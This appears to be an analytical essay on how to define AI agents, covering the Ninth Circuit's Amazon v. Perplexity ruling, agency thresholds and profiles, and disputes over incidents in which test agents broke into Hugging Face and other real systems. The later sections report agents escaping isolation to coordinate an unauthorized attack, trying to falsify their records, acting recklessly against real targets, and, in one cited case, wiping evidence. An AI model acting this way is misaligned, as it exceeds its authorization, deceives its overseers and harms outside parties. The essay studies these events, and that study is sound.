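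Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers directed the Assistant inside customers' accounts. The court answered that receiving screenshots and sending instructions don't by themselves amount to entry. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the court worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity gain access. California's law defines access more broadly, but it also focuses on whoever accesses the computer or causes the access, so that claim failed for the same reason.

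internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* observes that the user supplies the objective while the software determines much of what happens in between. Under Anthropic's definition, choosing those intermediate steps is exactly what makes a system an agent. The court nevertheless attributed the access to the person who had set the task. So the same Assistant can be an agent to an engineer and a tool to a judge, and neither of them has made a mistake.

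The court limited its decision to "access" under these laws and on this record. It left several matters open:

- **More control by the developer.** ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that the court declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent might itself access a website. A system that contacted Amazon from the developer's own servers might also be treated differently.
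- **The rest of the hacking claim.** The court didn't decide whether Perplexity lacked authorization or whether Amazon had suffered the required loss of $5,000.
- **Disguise.** Amazon complained that the Assistant didn't identify itself as an AI agent, which made it harder to block. The court mentioned the dispute in a footnote and didn't resolve it.
- **Other laws.** Perplexity might still be liable in tort, and Amazon may regulate its customers' use of agents through its terms of service.

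The decision also offers little guidance on agents that break into a system without being sent there. The Assistant's user had asked it to shop on Amazon, but no human decided on the break-in in the Hugging Face attack, which makes it much harder to find a person who intentionally gained access. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman raises the opposite worry, that Amazon might sue its own customers if the user is the one who accesses the site.

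The case isn't over, because the court ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to succeed on the evidence so far. *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that on September 10 the court rejected a further request from Amazon and left the ruling in place. Amazon then filed an amended complaint. It now alleges that Perplexity told the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Because the ruling depends heavily on how the Assistant works, a different account of the servers could change the conclusion about who did the accessing, even if the Assistant is still a tool.

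## Choosing the threshold

A judge has to decide whether a law applies to a system, but autonomy, planning and most other signs of agency come in degrees, so someone has to pick a threshold. Two systems close to the threshold but on opposite sides of it may be much more alike than two systems on the same side.

A definition that involves several properties also needs a rule for combining them. A thermostat scores high on autonomy, because it can run for years without supervision, but very low on planning. If we add the scores, its autonomy might place it above a coding agent that asks permission for every command. Requiring a minimum score on each property excludes the thermostat, but it also excludes a system that falls short on only one property, however high its other scores. The scores must also be comparable across cases, and raw MEG scores from different tasks are not.

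### Looking for a natural break

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind The Gap*, argue that the important change comes when a program stops running a model once per request and starts running it in a loop with tools. They deny that autonomy is a sliding scale. On their view, a very large model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older one has plenty if it runs in a loop and can write to a database. If they are right, running in a loop with tools is the threshold, and nobody has to choose a point on a scale.

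A break like this is worth using if it explains other differences that matter, and the loop does so fairly well. A system that sees the results of its actions can correct them and carry on, with nobody there to stop it. But there is more than one break to choose from, since a program can have either a loop or tools without the other, as two stages of the email program did. Systems with a loop also differ by degree, since one may stop after two calls and another after two thousand. Osmond and Jego's own proposed definition requires "minimal human intervention", which is also a matter of degree.

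Biologists also have trouble choosing a threshold. In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) find no consensus on when a self-organizing or goal-directed system becomes an agent. They set the threshold where a self-maintaining system begins to adjust how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of possible futures. Kagan and colleagues also look for a sharp change in mechanism, because behaviour can mislead us, but they set the threshold where a system's past activity changes how it processes information. People who agree to look at mechanisms therefore still have to explain why one change matters more than another.

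The break can also be a gap in the data. In the experiments by Orseau and colleagues, the probability that the triangle was an agent came out at 0.00 or 1.00 for every path except the random one, which got 0.08. Any cut-off between 0.08 and 1 would therefore give the same labels. The gap is partly due to the method, because evidence accumulates with each step and pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1. A triangle that stopped after three steps would often have received an intermediate probability. A gap between existing systems can also close when somebody builds a system that falls inside it.

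### Matching the clear cases

Another approach is to start with systems that nearly everyone agrees meet the definition and systems that nearly everyone agrees don't, and put the threshold between them. Bent quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who thinks a system that is prompted once is clearly not an agent, and one that takes high-level instructions, plans, uses tools and works through many steps clearly is. Ng sees a gray zone between the two. This method is sensible for a textbook or a news report, where a word should mean roughly what readers expect.

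Choosing a threshold that fits the clear cases gives little help with the disputed ones. If a payroll program scores 2 and a coding agent scores 9, any threshold above 2 and up to 9 fits both, and the systems people argue about score in that range. People also disagree about the clear cases. For example, McCarthy counts a thermostat as a believer, while Kagan and colleagues don't even count it as an agent.

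Sometimes no threshold fits, because the scale puts the clear cases in the wrong order. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, collect measures for different aspects of agency, including one for navigation. For a single successful trip it is

ℓ / max(p, ℓ),

where ℓ is the length of the shortest route and p the length of the route taken. Orseau and colleagues' triangle that went straight to a balloon scores 1, and the one that took 66 steps instead of 36 scores 0.55. Yet the detour was much the stronger evidence of a goal. A marble rolling down a straight chute also scores 1, so no cut-off on this measure would include the wandering triangle and exclude the marble. The measure works well for its real job, which is to compare systems that we already know are trying to get somewhere.

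### Weighing the two mistakes

We can also set the threshold by asking what each kind of mistake would cost. Suppose that an observer gives a system probability p of being an agent. Wrongly calling it an agent costs W, and missing a real agent costs M. The label "agent" then has an expected cost of (1 − p)W, and leaving the system out has an expected cost of pM. The label is the cheaper choice when

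p > W / (W + M).

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty for wrongly calling a system an agent (W) is 1 and the penalty for missing an agent (M) is 19. The cut-off is then 1/(1 + 19) = 0.05, so the random walker, with a 0.08 probability of being an agent, counts as one. Calling it an agent carries an average penalty of 0.92, while leaving it out carries one of 0.08 × 19 = 1.52. If both penalties are 1, the cut-off rises to 0.5 and the same walker, with the same behaviour, no longer counts as an agent, because the average penalty for leaving it out is now only 0.08.

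Here the label "agent" only means "treat this as an agent for now", so it can be right to apply it to something that is probably just moving at random rather than acting as an agent.

The method is suitable when the mistakes have real and roughly known costs. It also relies on several assumptions:

- **The probability is sound.** Orseau and colleagues gave agents and devices equal chances at the start. If the observer had expected only a quarter of such triangles to be agents, the same random path would give a probability of about 0.03, and the walker would no longer count.
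- **Both costs fit on one scale.** A wasted hour of an engineer's time is easy to price, but the mistreatment of something that might have feelings isn't.
- **The observer has to choose now.** With the unequal costs above, a test that settled the matter would be worth anything up to 0.92, so it may be better to keep watching.
- **There is something to be wrong about.** A "missed agent" has to be an agent whatever we call it.

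The last assumption is the most doubtful. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and for Abel and colleagues whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame. If we fix the frame and the definition, we can usually be wrong about a fact, such as whether Codex would change its plan if a command had a different effect. But two people who know everything about how Codex works may still disagree about how much autonomy is enough. Neither has made a factual mistake, so there is no p to put into the formula. They could still use the method for a more specific question, such as how likely Codex is to do damage if nobody watches it.

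The formula also works poorly when one kind of error is far worse than the other. If M is 999, the cut-off is 0.001, and a security team would have to monitor nearly everything, including thermostats.

### Settling on a number

Sometimes people set a threshold by agreeing on a number. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as able to pursue complex goals if it can take a high-level task and reliably make at least three tool calls without help. A minimum of two or four would have worked about as well. Such a number is defensible when having a shared line matters more than exactly where it falls, as with the voting age. It also lets two people check the same system and get the same answer.

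A threshold causes problems when someone benefits from staying below it. Osmond and Jego warn that if regulators define agentic AI as only the top two of five levels, they create a safe harbour for level 3 systems, which already have the tools and the loop. A numerical threshold can also become outdated. Making three tool calls in a row may once have set a product apart, but it wouldn't distinguish one current coding agent from another.

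### How purpose moves the cut-off

The two mistakes have different costs depending on what the label is for. The costs below are again invented.

| Purpose | A wrong "agent" means | A missed agent means | W and M | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for harm | Needless logs and reviews | Damage that nobody notices | 1 and 19 | 0.05 |
| Protecting possible welfare | Limits on useful work for no one's benefit | Harm to something that can be harmed | 1 and 4 | 0.20 |
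| Holding the system itself responsible | The people who controlled the risk escape blame | Someone pays for what they couldn't prevent | 4 and 1 | 0.80 |

A system with a probability of 0.3 would count for the first two purposes but not the third. The bar for responsibility is high because a bad definition could direct liability away from whoever controls the risk, a danger Osmond and Jego describe. Someone who worries more about punishing blameless users would set the bar lower.

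These purposes don't all concern the same property, though. If Veit is right that only sentient beings have welfare, the second purpose requires the probability that the system is sentient, which evidence of planning may hardly affect. A company would then need a separate probability for each purpose as well as a separate cut-off.

One purpose may need several thresholds. Keeping a copy of a retired model's weights is cheap, so a small chance that the model has interests could justify it. A promise never to switch the model off could be very expensive, and dangerous if the model misbehaved, so it would need much stronger evidence.

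### Reporting a profile instead

If every use needs its own line, it may be better to report how a system does on each property and let readers draw their own. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, do this with four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5. Three of them have simple scales (the "principal" is whoever the system works for):

| Level | Autonomy (A) | Goal complexity (GC) | Generality (G) |
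|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks, with the principal ready to take over | One goal that takes a longer sequence of actions | A family of tasks, such as board games |
| 3 | Does most tasks, with the principal's input on critical decisions | Subgoals, pursued fairly directly | Several quite different domains |
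| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Many subgoals to balance and put in order | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Creates its own goals without limit | All human cognitive tasks |

The fourth dimension, efficacy (E), depends on how much a system can change and where it acts. A system that only observes gets 0. One with a small impact gets 1 in a simulation, 2 if people have to carry out its suggestions, and 3 if it acts directly on the physical world. An intermediate impact adds one point, and a comprehensive impact adds two.

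Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo here means the whole program, not just its policy network. It gets a 3 for autonomy because it plays without human help, but a 1 for efficacy because it can affect only the game. A threshold of 3 on autonomy would include AlphaGo and exclude ChatGPT-3.5, and the same threshold on generality would do the reverse. The Waymo car and Claude can't be ranked overall, since the car is ahead on two dimensions and behind on one. Adding up the scores wouldn't help, because there is no reason to treat a step in generality as equal to a step in autonomy.

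The profile also helps people decide how to oversee a system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that a system at A.1 may need only periodic review, while one at A.4 may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. The system's efficacy helps determine its safety requirements, and its goal complexity indicates how hard it will be to check that it is doing what its users want.

### A profile for Codex

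Codex, counting both the model and its scaffold, has estimated ratings of A.3 or A.4, E.3 or E.4, GC.4 and G.4 on these scales.

Codex's autonomy depends on a setting. Staufer and colleagues found that command-line agents asked for confirmation before sensitive steps such as editing files, which fits A.3. If the user turns confirmation off and lets Codex work alone in an isolated folder, it fits A.4, even though the model and the task are the same. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue for this reason that autonomy is a design decision, separate from a system's capabilities.

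Efficacy is harder to score, because the scheme has no obvious place for software that acts directly on other software. Suppose Codex deletes a company's live database. No person carried out the deletion, so the environment isn't "mediated" in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's sense, but Codex hasn't touched a physical object either. If the impact is intermediate, Codex gets a 3 if we treat the environment as mediated and a 4 if we treat it as physical. The 4 seems fairer, since losing a database can be as hard to undo as denting a car.

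The other two ratings are easier. Codex can divide a large change into many parts and order them, but it doesn't create goals without limit. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a 3 for generality, and current models can do useful work in far more fields, much of it by writing code.

A level number means little without the name of its scale. Staufer and colleagues required at least A.3 for their index and treated it as equivalent to level 2 on Feng and colleagues' scale, which is based on the user's role (operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer). *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studies, which send email and run shell commands, at level 2 on Mirsky's scale. Level 3 on that scale requires an agent to recognize when a task is beyond it and hand over to a person. Morris and colleagues' scale, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, uses the name "agent" only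 for its top level, full autonomy.

A profile still needs thresholds. Four dimensions with six levels each have twenty boundaries, and somebody had to place every one. A mistake at one boundary usually matters less than a mistake about a single label, because the other three ratings stay the same.

### A minimum and a spectrum

Bent proposes keeping the label "agent" and adding a profile. To count as an agent at all, a system must meet three requirements from earlier sections: it must have a lasting, measurable effect on its environment, plan in several steps towards adaptable goals, and maintain an awareness of its environment between interactions.

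Systems that pass then get a level on each of five dimensions: threshold, intermediate or advanced. Bent rates several kinds of system, including these:

| Dimension | Robot vacuum cleaner | Personal assistant built on a language model | Smallville's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental interaction | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Goal-directed behaviour | Threshold | Intermediate | Intermediate |
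| Temporal coherence | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |
| Learning and adaptation | Can't improve with experience | Threshold | Intermediate |
| Autonomy | Intermediate | Intermediate | Intermediate to advanced |

The scheme has no learning level that fits the vacuum cleaner, because even the lowest requires some improvement from data and this robot doesn't improve. It still counts as an agent, because learning isn't among the three requirements. Yet Bent gives the inability to learn as one reason why old expert systems, which answer questions from fixed rules, are not agents. Bent's other reason, that they don't act on an environment, is enough by itself and fits the scheme better. Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, avoid this gap by starting each of their eight dimensions with a "non-agentic" level.

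Ferreira also sets a minimum with degrees above it. A system must have all five of Ferreira's elements, but each can be partial. This minimum is easy to state, but people can still disagree about how much of an element is enough. Bent's requirements have the same weakness, because terms like "lasting" and "several steps" also need thresholds.

Some researchers prefer a broad definition and fear that a strict one would discourage unusual work. Bent answers that the dimensions leave room for variety. This is true of the spectrum, but the minimum limits variety because it is meant to exclude some systems.

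### Do laws need a line?

One objection to profiles is that a law can't use them. A duty to register a system either applies or doesn't, and a developer needs to know which before releasing it.

Lawmakers need to specify which systems a law covers, but they don't have to rely on the word "agent" to do it. Schuett (2021), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, makes a similar point about the term "AI" and advises lawmakers to start from the risks they want to reduce. They can then name the sources of those risks, such as facial recognition or the ability to interact physically with the environment. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the EU's AI Act deliberately leaves "agent" undefined so that the law doesn't need rewriting whenever the technology changes.

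Osmond and Jego criticize the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy" for treating autonomy as a matter of degree. They would prefer the law to address what developers control, such as a system's permissions and the isolated environment it runs in. Their preference is compatible with the Act's wording, because a broad phrase can bring Codex under the Act while more specific rules set out what its developer has to do.

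A rule of the second kind might require a log from any system that can change a live database without a person's approval. It would cover both Codex and a ten-line script. Courts would not have to decide whether either is an agent, but they would still have to decide what counts as approval, for example whether a user who clicks "yes" to two hundred requests without reading them has approved them.

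## What disputes about current systems turn on

People who disagree about whether an AI system has goals may be talking about different systems, using different definitions, expecting different behaviour or fearing different consequences. How to resolve the disagreement depends on which of these is causing it.

| They differ about | How to recognize it | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The unit | One means the network, the other the network with its tools | Naming each system and judging it separately |
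| The definition | They expect the same behaviour in every situation but describe it differently | Stating both definitions and choosing one for the purpose |
| The facts | They expect different results from the same test | Running the test |
| The stakes | They accept or resist a word because of what might follow from it | Arguing about costs, responsibility and values |

Two people who disagree about whether a system has goals or beliefs may disagree about what the system includes, what it will do, or only what a word means. They can find out which by each saying what they count as part of the system and what they expect it to do in particular situations, without using the disputed word. For example, one engineer may think that Codex wants the tests to pass, while another thinks that it wants nothing. Each can predict what Codex would do if a user told it that nobody would ever run the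 tests. If their predictions differ, they can try it. If they agree about this and every other case they can think of, an experiment won't help, because they disagree only about the word "wants".

Experiments can settle disputes about facts, but not disputes about definitions or values, though the results may be relevant to those too. For example, a definition that never helps anyone predict anything is a poor choice, and researchers can test whether a word misleads people. People still have to decide what the definition is for, or how much a given harm matters.

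### "It only predicts text"

Coding agents now finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, yet some people still say that the models behind them only predict text. In July 2026, the computer scientist Cal Newport used this argument to play down the break-in at Hugging Face. Newport writes that a language model can't break into anything on its own, because it only generates reasonable next tokens and the harness does the rest. That is true of the model alone, but people who call Codex an agent usually mean the model together with its harness. So far, then, the two sides differ only about whether they are describing the model or the combined system.

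Naming the unit doesn't show which part of it made a particular choice. On Newport's own account, the model came up with the plan to attack Hugging Face and the harness carried it out. We could test such a claim by replacing the model but keeping the harness, then replacing the harness but keeping the model, to see which change affects the plans.

The writer Eryk Salvaggio extends the claim to whole agents. In Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue*, he accepts that agents succeed at tasks and that training on problems with checkable answers has changed what they write, but he maintains that they still work by predicting the next token. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander draws the opposite conclusion from much the same facts about training. He argues that early training teaches a model to predict text, but later training on coding, hacking and games gives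 it goals based on succeeding at tasks.

Disputes arise partly because "predicts" changes meaning when a language model is further trained with rewards for finishing tasks. Before that training, the probability of a token estimates how existing text would continue. Afterward, it is how often the system will output that token, and it may not estimate any existing text. AlphaGo's policy network went through a similar change when its training moved from imitation to self-play.

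The tests of Orseau, MacDermott and Kenton and their colleagues don't depend on the form of a system's output, so "it only produces tokens" is not a valid objection under any of them. Keshet's definition doesn't concern performance, so the day-long tasks are irrelevant to it. Under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, the question remains open until someone finds out whether the system searches for good outcomes.

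A factual disagreement remains if "only predicts text" means that the agent follows familiar patterns whether or not they work. To test this, we could give the agent an unfamiliar project with confident but wrong documentation. If it keeps following the documentation after its tests fail, people should doubt that it has the goal of working software. If it reliably drops the documentation and finds what works, people who say it only predicts text should doubt their view. Toh and colleagues' best agents learned to use tools with meaningless names, which already counts against that view. The disagreement is no longer factual if someone replies that whatever the agent writes was by definition the likeliest text.

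### Did the agents at Hugging Face do as they were told?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation organization METR, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way.

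Several commentators had already rejected the word "rogue". In Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face*, the cybersecurity professor Oli Buckley compares the models to a dog that is told to fetch a ball and runs to the park through an open gate. Daniel Hulme, who runs an AI safety company, says in the same article that models, unlike humans, don't have intent. Masnick wrote in early August that such bots were doing literally what people had asked, which was to "accomplish some goal by any means necessary".

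The last claim is factually wrong. Wijk and colleagues found that each agent was instructed to use one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail. Many agents acknowledged in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope, and one wrote that the user had authorized only the target server. The agents were given the goal but were not told to pursue it this way. A system can pursue a goal that somebody else set while breaking the rules for reaching it, so "pursued a goal" and "did as they were told" are alternatives only if we assume that a goal from outside can't be a system's own.

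Another factual question is who told the agents what to do. Once the agents could exchange messages, they also received requests and assignments from one another. A researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they complied. Determining whether it did was outside the investigation's scope.

### How the investigators inferred a motive

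Wijk and colleagues had the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' raw reasoning, and used language models to do most of the reading. For the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, a model listed every motive it detected. It listed interest in the scorer (the program that would grade them) for 97 agents, interest in solutions or records of earlier attempts for 89, and interest in helping other agents for 21. It classified information about the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%.

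These shares are rough because the investigators did not check the labels in detail and considered the two leading motives hard to tell apart. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that did the labelling. Nearly all the others ran on an unreleased model that the investigators couldn't query.

What the agents did is better evidence than the labels. They worked out the correct answers to their tasks within hours, but carried on because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI used no such check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers. If they had wanted only the answers, they should have stopped once they had them. Wanting to pass, and having a false belief about the scorer, explains why they looked for information about it and tried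 to falsify their own records. One coordinating agent seems to have lost interest in the attack when others found no link between Hugging Face and its own test, as we would expect if the break-in was only a means of passing.

Wanting to pass doesn't explain everything the agents did. Some ended their own runs early so that others could learn about the scorer, although several of these thought they could no longer pass. Another abandoned a similar experiment to avoid the risk of spoiling its own result.

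An experiment could distinguish between these motives. We would convince fresh copies of the model that the scorer checks only the answer. If they submitted the answer and stopped, that would support the view that they wanted to pass. If they kept exploring Hugging Face or working for the other agents, anyone who holds that view should change their mind. Nobody can run this experiment for now, because the investigators have no access to the model and OpenAI told them that its own researchers don't either.

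The agents pursued a goal under the definitions based on whether a goal predicts behaviour, or on whether a system adapts when it learns that its actions have different effects. Their motives don't matter under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, because the agents didn't depend on the result for their existence. Their motives also don't matter under the Ninth Circuit's reading of the hacking law, which holds that only a person can gain access.

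### Agreeing on the facts and disagreeing about "rogue"

Buckley and Alexander accept the same facts but disagree about the word. Both hold that OpenAI set the task and relaxed its safeguards, and that the models found a way to succeed that nobody had intended. Neither thinks the models acted out of malice. Alexander grants that the AI was in some sense "only doing what it was told", but adds that this was how misalignment was always going to work. His example is the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI that is told to make paperclips and destroys the world to make more of them.

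They use different definitions of "rogue", and Alexander mentions another, from Samuel Hammond:

| A system is rogue if it | Who uses this sense | Were these agents rogue? |
|---|---|---|
| Develops an agenda of its own | Buckley | No |
| Pursues its task in harmful ways that its makers didn't intend | Alexander | Yes |
| Has escaped its servers and acts to evade human control | Hammond | No |

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) also calls the agents rogue, because they entered Hugging Face's networks without any human's knowledge or approval. It notes that the models' weights stayed on OpenAI's computers, so the agents were not rogue in Hammond's sense. Further transcripts could change a verdict in this table, but they could not show which of the three senses is right. Buckley, for example, should reconsider if transcripts showed that the agents had attacked systems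 of no use for their task.

### One agent or twelve hundred?

Salvaggio objects that "1,200 agents" are really one model run 1,200 times. By contrast, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote of agent "civilizations" whose members felt frustration and died. The Korea Times' *Don't be seduced by the language of AI* (2026) criticizes his description.

Salvaggio is right that the agents shared weights, apart from the small share that ran on a second model. But counting them as one system on that basis doesn't explain why they did different things. One asked the others whether it could email the owner of a dataset. Another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed. To describe this exchange, we need at least two units with different information and roles. Treating the whole group as a unit also helps explain what happened, because agents divided up the work and passed assignments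 on. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinator.

None of this requires AI systems to have feelings or to die. If "death" means that a run ended, Patel and the critics agree on what happened. If it means that something was harmed, they disagree about welfare, and records of who sent which message are poor evidence about welfare.

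### What people fear from the words

Some critics resist the word "rogue" because they worry about who will get the blame. Ann Dooms, a professor at VUB in Brussels, argues that anthropomorphism shields serious technical blunders from scrutiny. The neuroscientist Anil Seth, quoted in Furze's *Rogue AI*, says it distracts from lax safeguards and encourages arguments for AI rights. Salvaggio fears that the people who build and deploy these systems will use the results to avoid blame. Alexander, by contrast, worries that people who say the AI only did its job will miss a warning.

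Whether such language shifts blame is partly an empirical question. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people to judge an invented case in which an AI system hacks bank accounts to make money for a user. Participants rated the blame from 0 to 100:

| What happened | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
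| The user told the AI to hack accounts | 47 | 87 |
| The user asked for money, and the AI chose to hack | 74 | 50 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73 | 49 |

Blame shifted to the AI when it chose the means, and hardly changed when it also chose the goal. Buckley and Alexander disagree about whether the agents had an agenda of their own, so that question may matter less to the public than they suppose. In another version, participants also learned about the developer and judged that it played a large causal role. Learning about the developer reduced how much they attributed to the user, but not how much they attributed to the AI, which suggests that people can hold an AI system and its maker responsible together.

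The experiment didn't compare different wordings, so it doesn't show whether the word "rogue" protects companies from blame. Researchers could test this by describing one incident in two ways, as agents going rogue and as a failed safeguard, and asking people how much the company was to blame. If the answers were the same, Dooms would have less reason to object to the word. A survey still couldn't settle how much responsibility OpenAI should bear.

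### What Anthropic's verdict needs

Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had also broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic first said that Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, after a longer study of the incidents, which by then numbered four, Anthropic withdrew this explanation. It said that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had no goals beyond the task and never tried to conceal what they did.

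Each part of that verdict needs a different attribution, and most of them need less than the words suggest.

| Part of the verdict | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| The models pursued the task | The task predicts what they did; the goal can come from the prompt |
| They were reckless | Signs of possible harm did little to stop them |
| Their reasoning was biased | They read the same evidence differently when it stood in the way of the task |
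| They had no further goals | No other goal is needed to explain what they did |
| They didn't conceal anything | The records contain no attempt to hide evidence |

Anthropic defines recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. That is a disposition, so a model could have it without believing that anyone would be harmed. In criminal law, recklessness usually means being aware of a serious risk and ignoring it, which requires something like a belief. A reader who takes the word in the legal sense will wrongly conclude that Anthropic found awareness of risk as well as the disposition.

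During the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 clearly treated what it saw as a sign of the real internet in only about 1% of its actions. When researchers showed the same outputs one at a time to fresh copies of the model, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. This difference is evidence of bias because it shows that the context changed how the model interpreted the outputs, but it doesn't show that the model knew the truth and suppressed it.

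The findings about further goals and concealment cover only these incidents, so they do not describe Mythos 5 in general. Anthropic left out a separate case that the UK's AI Security Institute had reported. In that case, according to Fortune (2026), agents running on a Mythos model wiped evidence of what they had done.

A guest on a BBC programme, quoted in Fortune, said that Anthropic's agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". This is closer to the truth for Anthropic's agents than for OpenAI's, because Anthropic's prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. But when researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 who had authorized an attack on a real company, it answered every time that nobody had.

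The models also did not pursue their tasks unconditionally. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, failed because of another configuration error, and tried seven more times. Researchers also reran an unreleased model from the point where its original target had shut down, but gave it permission to stop if the task had become impossible. It gave up within four turns in every run. The goal "find the answer unless you are allowed to stop" predicts this behaviour better than the goal "find the answer".

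### What did Mythos 5 believe?

Anthropic's researchers could change the evidence in front of a model and run it again, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. More evidence that the target was a real company made little difference to Opus 4.7, which acted against the target in 69% of runs before the change and 67% after. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and in most of those runs the model only read data. On a dispositional account, the drop is good evidence that the model had believed it was authorized, since changing that belief changed what it did.

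Mythos 5 is harder to interpret. Just before it committed to the most harmful step, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs, about as often as before. Only telling it outright that the host was on the public internet stopped it from taking that route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

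At least three explanations fit these results. The model may have believed it was in a simulation and merely mentioned the other possibility. It may have thought the internet was probably real, but given little weight to harm that wasn't certain. Or its remarks about simulation may have had little to do with its choices, which followed from what it was already doing. Another test gives some support to the last explanation. Researchers reminded the model which systems it was allowed to touch, and it stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if it came three turns earlier.

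This is an empirical question, and Anthropic's attempts to answer it by examining the model's internal activity were inconclusive. One tool, which describes a network's internal activity in words, indicated that the environment was real in 19% of the actions where the model wrote that it was simulated, but the tool sometimes produces false descriptions. A better test would be to find the internal state that distinguishes real systems from simulated ones, edit it while leaving the text unchanged, and see whether the model stops. If it did, the state would meet Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use, and we could check what it indicated during the incident. If the edit changed only what the model wrote, the remarks about simulation would look more like commentary than the reason for its actions.

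Not everyone would accept the result as an answer. It would matter most to followers of Fodor or Dretske, who think of beliefs as internal states. An interpretationist would give more weight to further reruns that varied the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm. For Davidson, the experiment would be irrelevant unless the model also had the concept of belief. Anthropic reports that its own researchers, looking at the same transcripts, sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.
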